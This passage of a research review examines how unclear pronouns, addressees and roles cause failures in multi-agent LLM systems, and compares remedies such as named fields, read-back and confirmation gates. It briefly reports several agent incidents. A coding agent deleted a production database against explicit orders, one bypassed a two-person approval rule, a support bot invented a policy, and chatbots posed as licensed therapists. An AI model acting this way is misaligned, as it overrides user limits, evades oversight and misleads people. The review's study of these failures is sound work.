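The agreement figures allow a rough conversion from share of labels to share of traces. An accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77 are consistent with o1 and the experts each marking about 15% of the possible labels as present, or about two of the 14 modes per trace. A mode with 6.8% of the labels would then occur in roughly 15% of traces. This assumes that Cemri and colleagues counted accuracy label by label, and that the traces they used to check o1 were typical.

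The figures also depend on the version of the work. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an early version, listed 18 failure modes in four categories, drawn from five systems. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later version based on more than 200 traces attributed 36.94% of failures to misalignment between agents. In the third version, the share was 32.3%. The collection of traces had grown about eightfold by then, so the drop doesn't show that agents had become better at working together.

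*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives almost the same percentages and presents them as rates in its own agents' runs. Two separate sets of runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely on every failure mode, so its figures shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Six modes with more than one cause

Six MAST failure modes resemble the confusions between agents. The table gives each mode's share in the third version, one way unclear reference could lead to it, and one other possible cause.

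| Failure mode | Share of labels | How unclear reference could lead to it | What else could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | Reviewer takes "you" to mean itself and does Coder's job | The agent disregards clear instructions |
| Losing conversation history | 2.8% | An agent takes its own earlier messages for somebody else's and disregards them | The software cuts off old messages |
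| Resetting the conversation | 2.2% | An agent takes an opening message meant for a newcomer as addressed to itself | The software restarts the session |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Coder settles on one of the groups that "we" could mean | The task leaves out a date or file format |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | "It" sends the agent to the wrong table | One suggestion leads to another until the agents lose sight of the aim |
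| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The agent thinks the message is for someone else | The agent overlooks the message |

Lost history is more often a cause of unclear reference than a result of it, as in the handoffs that left out an antecedent.

Failing to ask for clarification is the closest match, since an agent can fail this way only if something was unclear. But the label doesn't record what was unclear. A programmer agent that guesses at a missing file format gets the same label as one that guesses who "we" refers to.

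By the conversion above, role violations would occur in about 3% of MAST's traces, while some sales negotiations show high rates of echoing. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the judge of the negotiations checked only for echoing, while o1 checked for 14 failure modes. Many of the systems in MAST also do different work, such as writing software or solving problems as a team.

Together the six modes have 22.6% of the labels, but unclear reference could cause a larger share of failures than that, because it can also lead to other modes. If Planner writes "We will fix it" and two agents each make the same repair, an annotator might record step repetition, which has 15.7% of the labels. Unclear reference could also cause far fewer failures, since every failure in the six modes could have another cause.

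Failure labels can hide the confusion that caused a failure. In the case where Reviewer misread Planner's "I" and "you" and deleted the old table too early, an annotator could correctly label the failure as disobeying a role, failing to ask for clarification and incorrect verification, but none of those labels would show that it misread the pronouns. An agent that understood Planner perfectly but was careless about backups and ignored its own role could receive the same labels.

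### Symptoms and causes

A failure mode usually describes a symptom that an observer can see in the trace. The cause is whatever would have to change to prevent the failure. Cemri and colleagues point out that the same symptom can have different root causes. For instance, when one agent lacks information that another had, the second agent may have withheld it, the first may have ignored it, or the software may have dropped it. MAST has a separate mode for each of these, but it doesn't distinguish the reasons an agent might ignore a message, such as a mistake about who it was addressed to.

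*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies MAST to more than 1,600 failed runs and gives each run one primary mode, meant to capture the dominant reason for the failure, as well as any others that apply. The primary mode comes from the same list of 14, which has no mode for an unclear "you", so even the primary labels can't be used to count the failures it causes.

Judges may disagree even about what kind of failure occurred. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three extra models the same final answers, correct answers and definitions of failure, and they sometimes classified the failures differently, for example when a system apologised and said it couldn't answer. These judges saw only the final answer, so their task was harder than labelling a whole trace. But judges could still disagree about a whole trace. *MAADBench* (2026) cites earlier research that found that many multi-agent failures have several plausible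 explanations because the agents depend on each other in complicated ways.

*EAIR* (2026) re-examined 100 of MAST's traces and found a pattern that fits unclear reference fairly well. An AI auditor inspected the traces without seeing the original labels and reported problems in 29. In several of these, one agent's error, doubt or condition got lost in a handoff, and the next agent treated the matter as an established fact, a completed step or independent confirmation.

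False confirmation can arise when an agent loses track of who said something. Suppose Coder reports that the backup is complete and Planner repeats this without naming Coder. Reviewer may then count two sources instead of one. But Reviewer could also know where the claim came from and trust it too much.

The 29% isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary systems, because the researchers sampled evenly across frameworks and tasks. They checked that every finding pointed to a real passage in the trace, but this doesn't show that the auditor understood the passage correctly.

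### Failed debates

Unlike MAST, a taxonomy from Virginia Tech concentrates on communication. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents work on 7,300 tasks from eight datasets, on subjects including finance, medicine, ethics and programming. The agents got 3,543 wrong, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round.

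In most tasks other than programming, the agents debated. Each agent answered independently in the first round, then read the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence before revising its own answer. The debate ended when the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose an answer.

Language models did much of the work of sorting errors into six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination, and use of tools or evidence. To check the result, Pitre and colleagues had three annotators who had not yet seen the taxonomy describe what went wrong in each of 200 failed runs. About 98% of the errors the annotators described fitted one of the six categories. The automatic labels matched the final human labels well for these six categories, with an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match.

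Recovery errors occurred in 94.9% of the failed runs and consensus errors in 83.4%. The agents typically agreed too early on a wrong answer, or kept a wrong view of the problem after one of them had corrected it. Unlike MAST's percentages, these are shares of failed runs, and they add up to far more than 100% because one run can contain several errors.

Pitre and colleagues then compared 500 successful debates with 2,277 failed ones from the same six datasets. Coordination errors appeared in 14% of the successes and 53% of the failures, but many of these errors probably had nothing to do with confusion about roles. One of the most frequent specific errors was a failure by the moderator or supervisor, which occurred in 12.0% of successes and 42.5% of failures. A moderator can pick the wrong answer even when it attributes every message correctly.

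Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also flawed because successes and failures were labelled differently. A model labelled the successes without knowing their outcomes, while the procedure for the failures assumed that something had gone wrong. Communication errors, the category whose name comes closest to unclear reference, appeared in 34.6% of successes but only 18.4% of failures. Pitre and colleagues attribute this to minor faults that only the procedure for the successes detected, and they draw conclusions only from large gaps. The coordination gap is large, but its exact size is doubtful.

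Debates of this kind give agents few chances to confuse addressee or role. Every agent has the same question, and every explanation is for the whole group, so it hardly matters whom "you" refers to. All the agents have the same permissions. An agent can use a message only to change its own answer, and the others can still object in the next round. On Planner's channel, by contrast, an agent that misreads one message can delete a table before anyone replies.

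*Ask Your Advisor* notes that several of MAST's failure modes can't occur unless agents communicate, so a comparison of failure rates has to account for how each system lets its agents communicate. Similarly, a system in which every message is addressed to everyone will have almost no addressee errors, even if its models are poor at detecting addressees.

Pitre and colleagues also compared setups that differed in only one design choice, using the same questions for each. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures. But the roles, which had names such as Skeptic, Verifier and EvidenceReader, mostly described different ways to approach a shared question. If the Skeptic starts to behave like the Verifier, the group loses a little variety. We can't infer from this result what happens when roles determine who may delete data.

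Letting agents retrieve relevant texts made far more difference, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two datasets of questions that require several facts. Missing facts evidently caused many of the failures, at least on those questions.

Confusion about the speaker could still affect a debate without being visible in the labels. An agent that mistook another's "I chose B" for its own earlier answer might switch to B, and an annotator would probably record answer drift or premature consensus. Pitre and colleagues warn against treating their labels as definitive explanations of why a system failed. They also say that their debates don't represent software development or long tasks in which agents work through files and tools, where a misread handoff could do more damage.

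### A category for misread references

Abbaschian's taxonomy of misunderstanding does name the problem. It has 11 mechanisms, one of which is referential misalignment, in which the speaker and listener connect the same expression to different people, things, times or places. In Abbaschian's notation, the listener chooses the referent

r̂ = argmax p(r | Y, K, c)

where r is a possible referent, Y is the message received, K is what the listener knows and assumes, and c is the remaining context. In words, the listener picks the most probable referent given everything available. Misalignment occurs when this differs from the intended referent in a way that matters. If Finisher takes "the old table" to mean customers_2021, it may have made a sensible choice from what it knew and still drop the wrong table.

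By Abbaschian's definition, a difference between what the speaker meant and what the listener understood matters if it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion. An unclear word doesn't count as a misunderstanding if the listener reads it correctly. This rule is useful for counting such failures because messages contain far more unclear pronouns than harmful misreadings.

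Ambiguous pronouns fall under another mechanism, encoding ambiguity, in which the wording allows several readings and the listener picks the wrong one. Reviewer's reading of "you" seems to fit both mechanisms. Abbaschian's coding manual has a test for separating similar mechanisms, but two annotators might still classify the same mistake differently.

Abbaschian's taxonomy is based on a synthesis of research from nine fields and on nine analysed dialogues. Abbaschian describes the roles assigned to the mechanisms as theoretical, not as measured frequencies, so the taxonomy can't show what proportion of failures comes from misread references. It also covers only two-party exchanges, which leaves out cases where an agent acts on a message meant for another recipient.

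Abbaschian also points out that misunderstandings nobody notices are the hardest to study. The evidence is best for the ones that people correct. A count based on failed runs would similarly miss confusions in runs that did not fail, such as the hotel booking that went through after the customer agent had begun to talk like the hotel.

### Incidents between people and agents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of real cases involving agents and people. They began with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents, kept 695 in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and a person, and sorted these into 12 failure modes. Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes.

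The mode "unclear agent role" applies to 88 incidents, or 12.7%. It means that people didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or what position it held, rather than that roles were ambiguous between agents. In 63 of the 88, the agent had little autonomy. Chatbots on Meta's AI Studio, for example, claimed to be licensed therapists and invented licence numbers.

The other 25 involved agents that did more on their own. A support agent for Cursor, a coding tool, signed its replies "Sam" and blamed a login fault on a company policy that didn't exist. Customers took this as an official statement, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. In Goffman's terms, the customers took the company to be the principal behind words that only the agent had composed. A receiving agent could make the same mistake about a message from an orchestrator, but the 88 incidents don't show how often that happens.

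The counts also do not show how often people are misled. The databases contain what journalists and others chose to report, and Wang and colleagues say that their counts describe this record, not how common each failure is in use. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If the rest were similar, about 230 relevant incidents are missing, or roughly a quarter of the total.

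Two of the incidents resemble the trouble on Planner's channel but don't seem to involve an unclear word. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database although the user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a service offline for about 13 hours. A deleted database or a misused permission is therefore poor evidence that an agent misread a pronoun, unless the messages show that it did.

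### Varying only the pronouns and the address

A direct test would change only the words that show who is meant and keep the task and the rest of each message the same. Luo and Laban did something similar with role labels when they changed the form of the history but not its content. Pitre and colleagues compared setups that differ in one respect, which would also be a good model.

Researchers could take recorded runs, stop each one just before an unclear message reaches its recipient, and continue it from there with different wordings of the message. One version would keep the original, "We agreed to drop the old table. You can go ahead once I have backed it up." Another would be "The user and Planner agreed to drop customers_2019. Coder can go ahead once Planner has backed it up." The model, instructions, tools and labels would stay the same. The clearer version could contain only what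 the sender meant, as shown by its own history.

Names make a message longer and perhaps more noticeable, so a third version should add about as many words without clarifying anything. Further versions could clarify "we", "you" and "I" in every combination, from none to all three. These eight wordings would be enough to show which unclear word causes failures and whether one makes another more harmful.

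The researchers should measure what the agents do. Software can record which agent dropped which table and whether the backup was complete, so the main result wouldn't depend on a judge's opinion. The researchers would also have to run every version many times, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

If a fraction f₁ of the runs fails with the original wording and f₂ with the clear wording, the share of failures that clear wording would prevent is

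(f₁ − f₂) / f₁

If the failure rates were 20% and 15%, that share would be a quarter. Researchers would need about 900 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Comparing versions of the same case could reduce that number.

Researchers who write the unclear messages themselves can test whether the wording causes failures, but they can't measure what share of failures in real systems comes from it. To measure that, they would need a random sample of messages from ordinary runs, including the many messages in which every reference is clear.

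Researchers could also connect the result to the existing taxonomies by having annotators label the failures with MAST's 14 modes without knowing which wording each run had used. If clear wording made failures to ask for clarification much rarer but didn't change step repetition, researchers would know which of MAST's percentages unclear reference helps to explain.

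## What makes speaker, addressee and group explicit, and does it help?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that changes only the pronouns in agents' messages, so builders have to choose remedies on weaker evidence. They can attach names to each message, have agents write names instead of pronouns, use a more precise notation than English, or make agents check their interpretation of a message before they act on it.

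### Fields for sender and receiver

Researchers designed message formats for software agents long before language models existed. One influential format, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), dates from the early 1990s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later produced a similar format called the Agent Communication Language.

FIPA lists 13 elements that a message can have. The sender field names the agent that sent it, and the receiver field names the intended recipients. A reply-to field can send the answers to somebody else, and a conversation-id shows which exchange the message belongs to. The performative shows what the message does, such as making a request or giving information. Planner's message could look like this:

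- performative: request
- sender: Planner
- receiver: Coder
- conversation-id: database-cleanup
- content: "We agreed to drop the old table. You can go ahead once I have backed it up."

These fields show that "I" is Planner and "you" is Coder, so Reviewer can tell that its copy doesn't give it permission to delete anything. But they don't show who "we" are or which table is old. The documentation for Jadex, a toolkit for building agents, explains that the receiver has to interpret the content and warns that agents can interpret referring expressions differently.

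The performative also helps show what a message is meant to do. "We will fix it" can be a promise or a proposal, and a field marked "propose" would show which. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) give the example of "a car is coming", which may be information or a warning to move. They argue that builders should use structured languages for routine communication and keep ordinary language for tasks such as handling errors. Their position paper includes no experiment of its own, and they acknowledge the opposing view that ordinary language is good enough.

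A structured format removes ambiguity only from the parts it covers. Caxton's *FIPA Message Protocols*, the documentation of a small open-source project, goes further than the example above by structuring the content as well. Its sample message has a sender, a receiver, an action called "process_data" and a list of parameters. A message with the action "drop_table" and the parameter "customers_2019" would contain no pronoun to misread. But a sender couldn't use the format to express anything its designer hadn't foreseen, such as a doubt about whether another program still uses the table.

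### Fewer names in a newer protocol

Google introduced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in 2025. According to Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the protocol lets agents built by different companies work together without access to each other's internal state. The table compares FIPA's elements with the message fields listed in Google Cloud's developer reference page *Message*.

| What a reader may need to know | FIPA | A2A |
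|---|---|---|
| Who sent the message | sender | role, which gives only the type of sender |
| Whom it is for | receiver | no field |
| Where to send the reply | reply-to | no field |
| Which conversation it belongs to | conversation-id | contextId |
| Which task it belongs to | no field | taskId |
| What kind of act it performs | performative | no field |
| Who "we" refers to | no field | no field |

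Like the labels in a chat, the role field doesn't identify the individual sender. In ra2a, a code library for A2A, it can mark a sender as the user or client, as the agent or service, or as unspecified. If Planner sends tasks to Coder and Reviewer, Planner is the "user" and the other two are both "agent". This is fine while each pair communicates over its own connection, because the connection shows who is at the other end, but it becomes a problem when software copies messages from several connections into one history.

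A2A also has a metadata field where builders can put names. Solace Agent Mesh's *A2A Protocol*, the documentation of a framework for connecting agents, gives an example message with the role "user", the text "Analyze the quarterly sales data" and a metadata entry "agent_name" set to "analysis_agent". That is presumably the agent that should do the analysis, but "agent_name" could just as well refer to the sender, so the labels "from" and "to" would have been clearer.

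The software can add the sender's name automatically because it already has that information. Only the model writing the message can specify whom it is for and who "we" are, and it may get these wrong. The receiving model can use a name only if the software includes it in the text that model reads. A few names add perhaps ten or twenty tokens to each message.

No published experiment appears to have compared language-model agents with and without a full set of address fields. Xu's signed messages are good evidence for showing the sender's name, because they kept receivers from claiming their partner's priority as their own. Egocentric projection also depends on a stored sender. The evidence on receiver names is more indirect, since it comes from Al-Ratrout and colleagues' line about where speakers were looking.

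Software can also use the receiver field to decide who gets a message. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes this for agents that support the staff of a nuclear power plant. A person or a coordinating agent could ask one specialist a question without prompting every other agent to answer. On Planner's channel, Reviewer would never see "You can go ahead". This would prevent an addressee error, but Reviewer also couldn't object that no backup exists.

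Hildebrandt also suggests that an agent with nothing to add should log a "pass" with its reason. Someone reading the log could then tell whether Reviewer stayed silent because the request was for Coder, because the message never arrived, or because the software timed out. Each pass requires a call to the model, although the software can keep passes out of the other agents' histories. If every agent passes, somebody has to notice that nobody has taken the job. Hildebrandt bases these suggestions on research on conversation and teamwork, and reports no test of them.

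### Planner's message with names

A builder can instruct agents to write names in place of "I", "you" and "we", to list the members of a group, and to give every action one named owner. The table shows how this changes Planner's message.

| Version | Message | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "We agreed to drop the old table. You can go ahead once I have backed it up." | 17 | 75 |
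| Names | "The user and Planner agreed to drop customers_2019. Coder can go ahead once Planner has backed it up." | 18 | 101 |
| Names and owners | "The user and Planner agreed to drop customers_2019. Planner will back up customers_2019. Coder should drop customers_2019 once Planner reports that the backup is complete." | 25 | 171 |

Using names instead of "we", "you", "I" and "the old table" adds one word and about a third more characters. It makes clear who and what the message refers to, even when somebody forwards it without a header. The number of extra tokens depends on the model, since many models split a name like customers_2019 into several tokens.

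The longest version has more than twice as many characters as the original, and it also addresses role ambiguity. It assigns the backup to Planner, where the shorter versions only mention it as a condition. It also tells Coder to wait for Planner's report, so Coder doesn't have to look for a backup and risk finding the wrong one. The extra eight words are clearly justified in a message about deleting data, though they wouldn't be in one that just says "I agree".

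Names also have drawbacks. They don't help an agent that doesn't know its own name, like Nimbus on the Discord server. They also go out of date. If Finisher replaces Coder, no one will carry out a deletion assigned to Coder unless the software tells Finisher that it has inherited Coder's work. Names can also turn a vague claim into a false one. If Planner only assumed that the user had agreed, writing "the user and Planner" makes the claim false, although the user can spot a false claim more easily than a vague one.

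Tests of messages between agents support clearer wording in general, but they don't isolate the effect of pronouns. In Sun and colleagues' tests, repaired handoffs prevented forbidden actions just as well when they omitted who could resolve the obstacle, so the benefit didn't depend on the name.

### Rewriting roles and changing the structure

Builders can also state each agent's role more clearly in its instructions. Cemri and colleagues, who created the MAST taxonomy, tried this on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. They rewrote the role instructions so that only a senior agent could end a discussion. ChatDev then completed 34.4% of programming tasks, up from 25.0%.

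They also changed the system's structure. The original passed work through a fixed series of stages. The new version could send work back for further changes until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the others had dealt with every review comment. This version completed 40.6% of the tasks, 15.6 percentage points more than the original.

The three rates fit 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 tasks. If that was the size of the test, the improvements were three and five extra programs, and chance could account for much of the difference. The changes mainly clarified who had authority to finish, a matter of role ambiguity, but the second also gave the agents more opportunities to fix bugs. Cemri and colleagues conclude that such simple fixes aren't enough to make these systems reliable. Pitre and colleagues found no detectable effect from explicit roles in debates, which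 is another reason not to expect too much from role descriptions.

Hildebrandt recommends writing roles as operating instructions that say when an agent should speak, when it should pass and which claims it may not make. The sample instructions for an alarm monitor tell it not to infer the cause of an alarm unless someone asks. Hildebrandt adds that a role description is too weak without tool permissions to support it. If only Coder had permission to drop tables, the software would block Reviewer from dropping one after misreading "you".

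*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a way to search for better instructions automatically. The search begins with a simplified version of MetaGPT, another simulated software company, in about 400 lines of code. It changes the agents and the way they communicate, and in one of its three configurations it can also change how many agents there are. A model then labels each system's failures with MAST, and the system's score is

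1 / (1 + N)

where N is the total number of failures found. A system with no failures scores 1, and one with three scores 0.25. The score rewards fewer labelled failures whether or not the program works, so a search could improve it by having agents write less. It also can't show whether a new system succeeds because its references are clearer.

### Pronouns and tags that don't exist in English

Lojban is an invented language whose designers wanted every sentence to have only one grammatical structure. It has three words where English has "we". "Mi'o" means "you and I", "mi'a" means "I and others but not you", and "ma'a" means "you, I and others". It also has two words for "you", with "do" for the people addressed and "do'o" for the people addressed plus others. Linguists dispute whether spoken languages make this distinction.

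These words are as short as the English ones, but like other exclusive and inclusive pronouns, "mi'a" and "ma'a" don't specify who else is in the group, so Coder couldn't tell from either one whether the user approved the deletion. Only "mi'o" picks out a single group, and the reader still has to know who the addressee is.

A tag that lists a group's members shows exactly which participants are included, while clusivity shows only whether the addressee is.

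With tags, Planner's message might read, "We{Planner, user} agreed to drop the old table{customers_2019}. You{Coder} can go ahead once I{Planner} have backed it up." A person can read this without training, but it has 122 characters, compared with 101 for the version that uses only the names, because it keeps every pronoun and adds the name next to it.

Tags would save space mainly in larger groups. If six agents on a ten-agent channel make decisions together, Planner could define "the storage group" once and use that phrase afterwards, as a contract does with "the Sellers". But the reader needs the definition, and a handoff that drops it leaves the phrase without an antecedent. The definition also has to change whenever an agent joins or leaves the group.

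A compact notation makes logs harder for people to use. Very few people read Lojban, so an engineer investigating why a table had disappeared would need a translation, which could contain mistakes. Software could reliably convert membership tags into English, but if people will read the names anyway, it is simpler to have the agents write them.

Models also make mistakes with strict formats. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of multi-agent methods in a single code base, examined errors in AgentVerse, a system that begins by asking a model for a set number of agents in a particular format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, format errors made up 52.9% of the errors on a general knowledge test, 57.4% on a mathematics test and 22.3% on a science test, although the percentages in the table row for the science test add up to 102%. *MASLab* chose this case because it was an outlier, and newer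 models probably do better. Software can also force a model's output into a given format, which guarantees that a tag has the right form, but the names in it may still be wrong.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested Lojban's pronouns, or tags for the members of "we", in messages between agents. Taguchi and Sproat's models made many mistakes when they rewrote English in an invented grammar, so there is reason to doubt that agents would use a whole new language correctly. Adding one or two unfamiliar words to English would be easier, but for Planner's message, plain names are shorter than tags and more precise than Lojban.

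### Asking what a message means

Clearer writing depends on the sender noticing that something is unclear. Another approach is to have somebody ask for clarification, which Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested with agents in *AgentAsk*. Annotators first examined 824 logs of multi-agent runs and sorted the errors in messages between agents into four types. One of these, referential drift, occurs when an agent passes on a pronoun, variable name or record key without making clear what it refers to, and later agents interpret it differently.

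| Error in the message | Share in the 824 logs | Share in the later tests | Resolved with one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing detail | 29.1% | 36.8% | 82.5% |
| A wrong or damaged value | 36.8% | 30.9% | 75.4% |
| Referential drift | 27.3% | 20.7% | 58.3% |
| A task the agent isn't suited to | 6.8% | 11.6% | 49.5% |

MAST has no comparable category, so the 27.3% is some of the most direct evidence of how common unclear reference is in agents' messages. The four percentages add up to 100, so they compare the four types with each other and don't measure the share of failed tasks that clear wording would prevent. Referential drift also covers much more than pronouns.

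AgentAsk is a small model that reads each message passed between agents and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to say. With Planner's message, it might stop the handoff and ask Planner, "Who agreed to drop the table?" It would have to ask Planner because Coder could only guess the answer.

Lin and colleagues used two stages to train a model to ask clarifying questions. The model first imitated a stronger model's questions. In the second stage, it received +1 for a question that left nothing more to clear up, −1 for one that needed a follow-up, and 0 for staying silent. It was also penalised for asking repeatedly and given a further reward for a correct final answer.

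Adding AgentAsk to four multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o-mini raised their average scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming by about 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 4.69 points, but in the results that figure comes from a version in which GPT-5 asked the questions.

Lin and colleagues also measured time and cost on one set of mathematics problems. AgentAsk raised the score from 93.26% to 94.86%, took 8% longer and cost 4.9% more. GPT-5, asking the questions instead, raised it to 95.10% but took 29% longer and cost 34% more. GPT-4o-mini, the same model as the agents, raised it to 94.62%, so the questions seem to help even when the model asking them is no stronger than the agents.

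The tests don't show how much of the gain came from clearer references. The scores combine all four types of error, and a question such as "Are you sure this value is right?" can improve an answer without clarifying who or what a word refers to. "Resolved" means only that AgentAsk judged a second question unnecessary, so a confident wrong answer about what "it" refers to would count as resolved.

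Referential drift was harder to resolve than a missing detail. Lin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the models' tendency to make things up. Another possible reason is that one message can contain several unclear references. Planner's message has four, and asking who agreed would clear up only one.

Naik, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity*, built agents that check a question before a model answers it. One agent classifies the question as incomplete, ambiguous or normal, and another tries to rewrite it. Their definitions use an imaginary oracle that knows everything so far, including other participants' conversations. A question is incomplete if the oracle has no answer and ambiguous if it has more than one. In their example, child X is 4 feet tall and child Y's height is the square root of that. A model answers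 "+2 or −2" until a person points out that heights are positive.

Naik and colleagues tested the checks with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 Scout on six sets of questions and dialogues. The checks improved answers and shortened conversations with people, but they also needed more model calls and sometimes caused delays. These drawbacks outweighed the benefits when a question already had enough context. The tests covered question answering, not messages between working agents.

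Their definition fits Planner's message poorly. An oracle that had followed Planner's conversation with the user would know which table Planner meant and give one answer, so "Which table should Coder drop?" would count as normal. But Coder didn't see that conversation and couldn't tell which table to drop. For agents, a message is unclear if its reader can't interpret it, even if an oracle could.

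A checker that rewrites the question instead of asking the sender also risks changing its meaning. It may replace "the old table" with customers_2021 and pass on a clear, confident and wrong instruction. One advantage of a separate check is that it can ask whether each message is ambiguous. Dang and colleagues' models usually recognised an ambiguity only when asked about it.

### Repeating an instruction back

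Pilots repeat a controller's instructions over the radio so the controller can listen for mistakes. Nurses read telephone orders back to the doctor for the same reason. Repeating the message takes a few seconds and can reveal a misheard altitude or dose.

The software delivers the exact text, so agents don't mishear each other. If Coder repeats "We agreed to drop the old table", Planner learns only that the message arrived. To reveal a misunderstanding, Coder has to say what it thinks the instruction means, for example, "Coder will drop customers_2021 after Planner reports a complete backup. The user has approved this." Planner can then see that Coder has picked the wrong table.

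A restatement is the broadest of these remedies because it can expose a mistake about a referent, an addressee or a role. It takes two more messages and a wait for the reply. It also depends on Planner reading the restatement carefully, and an agent that tends to agree with its partner may confirm whatever it receives. Planner can confirm only what it knows, so the claim about the user's approval has to be checked with the user.

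The argument for read-back between agents is based on its use among people. No published experiment appears to have isolated its effect on unclear references between language-model agents. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, whose executor agents took far fewer forbidden actions when asked to check their authorisation before acting.

### Confirming before a deletion

Checking every message would be slow, so builders need a rule for when to do it. Suppose an agent has probability e of having misread a message, acting on a misreading would cost H, and a question costs q and always settles the matter. Asking is better than acting if

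eH > q

If a wrongful deletion is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a misreading is above 0.1%. If the action is easy to undo and a mistake is only five times as bad as asking, it should ask only when that chance is above 20%.

Agents may estimate e badly, since a misread message often seems clear. Requiring confirmation every time is safer for actions that nobody can undo. AgentAsk instead aims for the best results while keeping the average overhead of its questions within a limit, so it could perform well overall and still let through a misread message that deletes a table.

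The software can enforce the rule by refusing to drop a table until it has the exact table name, proof of a complete backup and the user's approval. The request for approval has to be explicit too. The user can check "Coder is about to drop customers_2019. Planner completed the backup at 14:20. Do you approve?", but "Shall we go ahead?" would again leave it unclear who is about to do what.

Hildebrandt goes further for nuclear plants and suggests that in many cases agents should at first only be able to read information, while people give all the commands. That makes many misreadings harmless, but the agents can do less and people have more to do. If agents ask for approval too often, people may start to approve requests without reading them. Hildebrandt warns that a system whose users have to read agents' messages continuously has only replaced analysis with monitoring.
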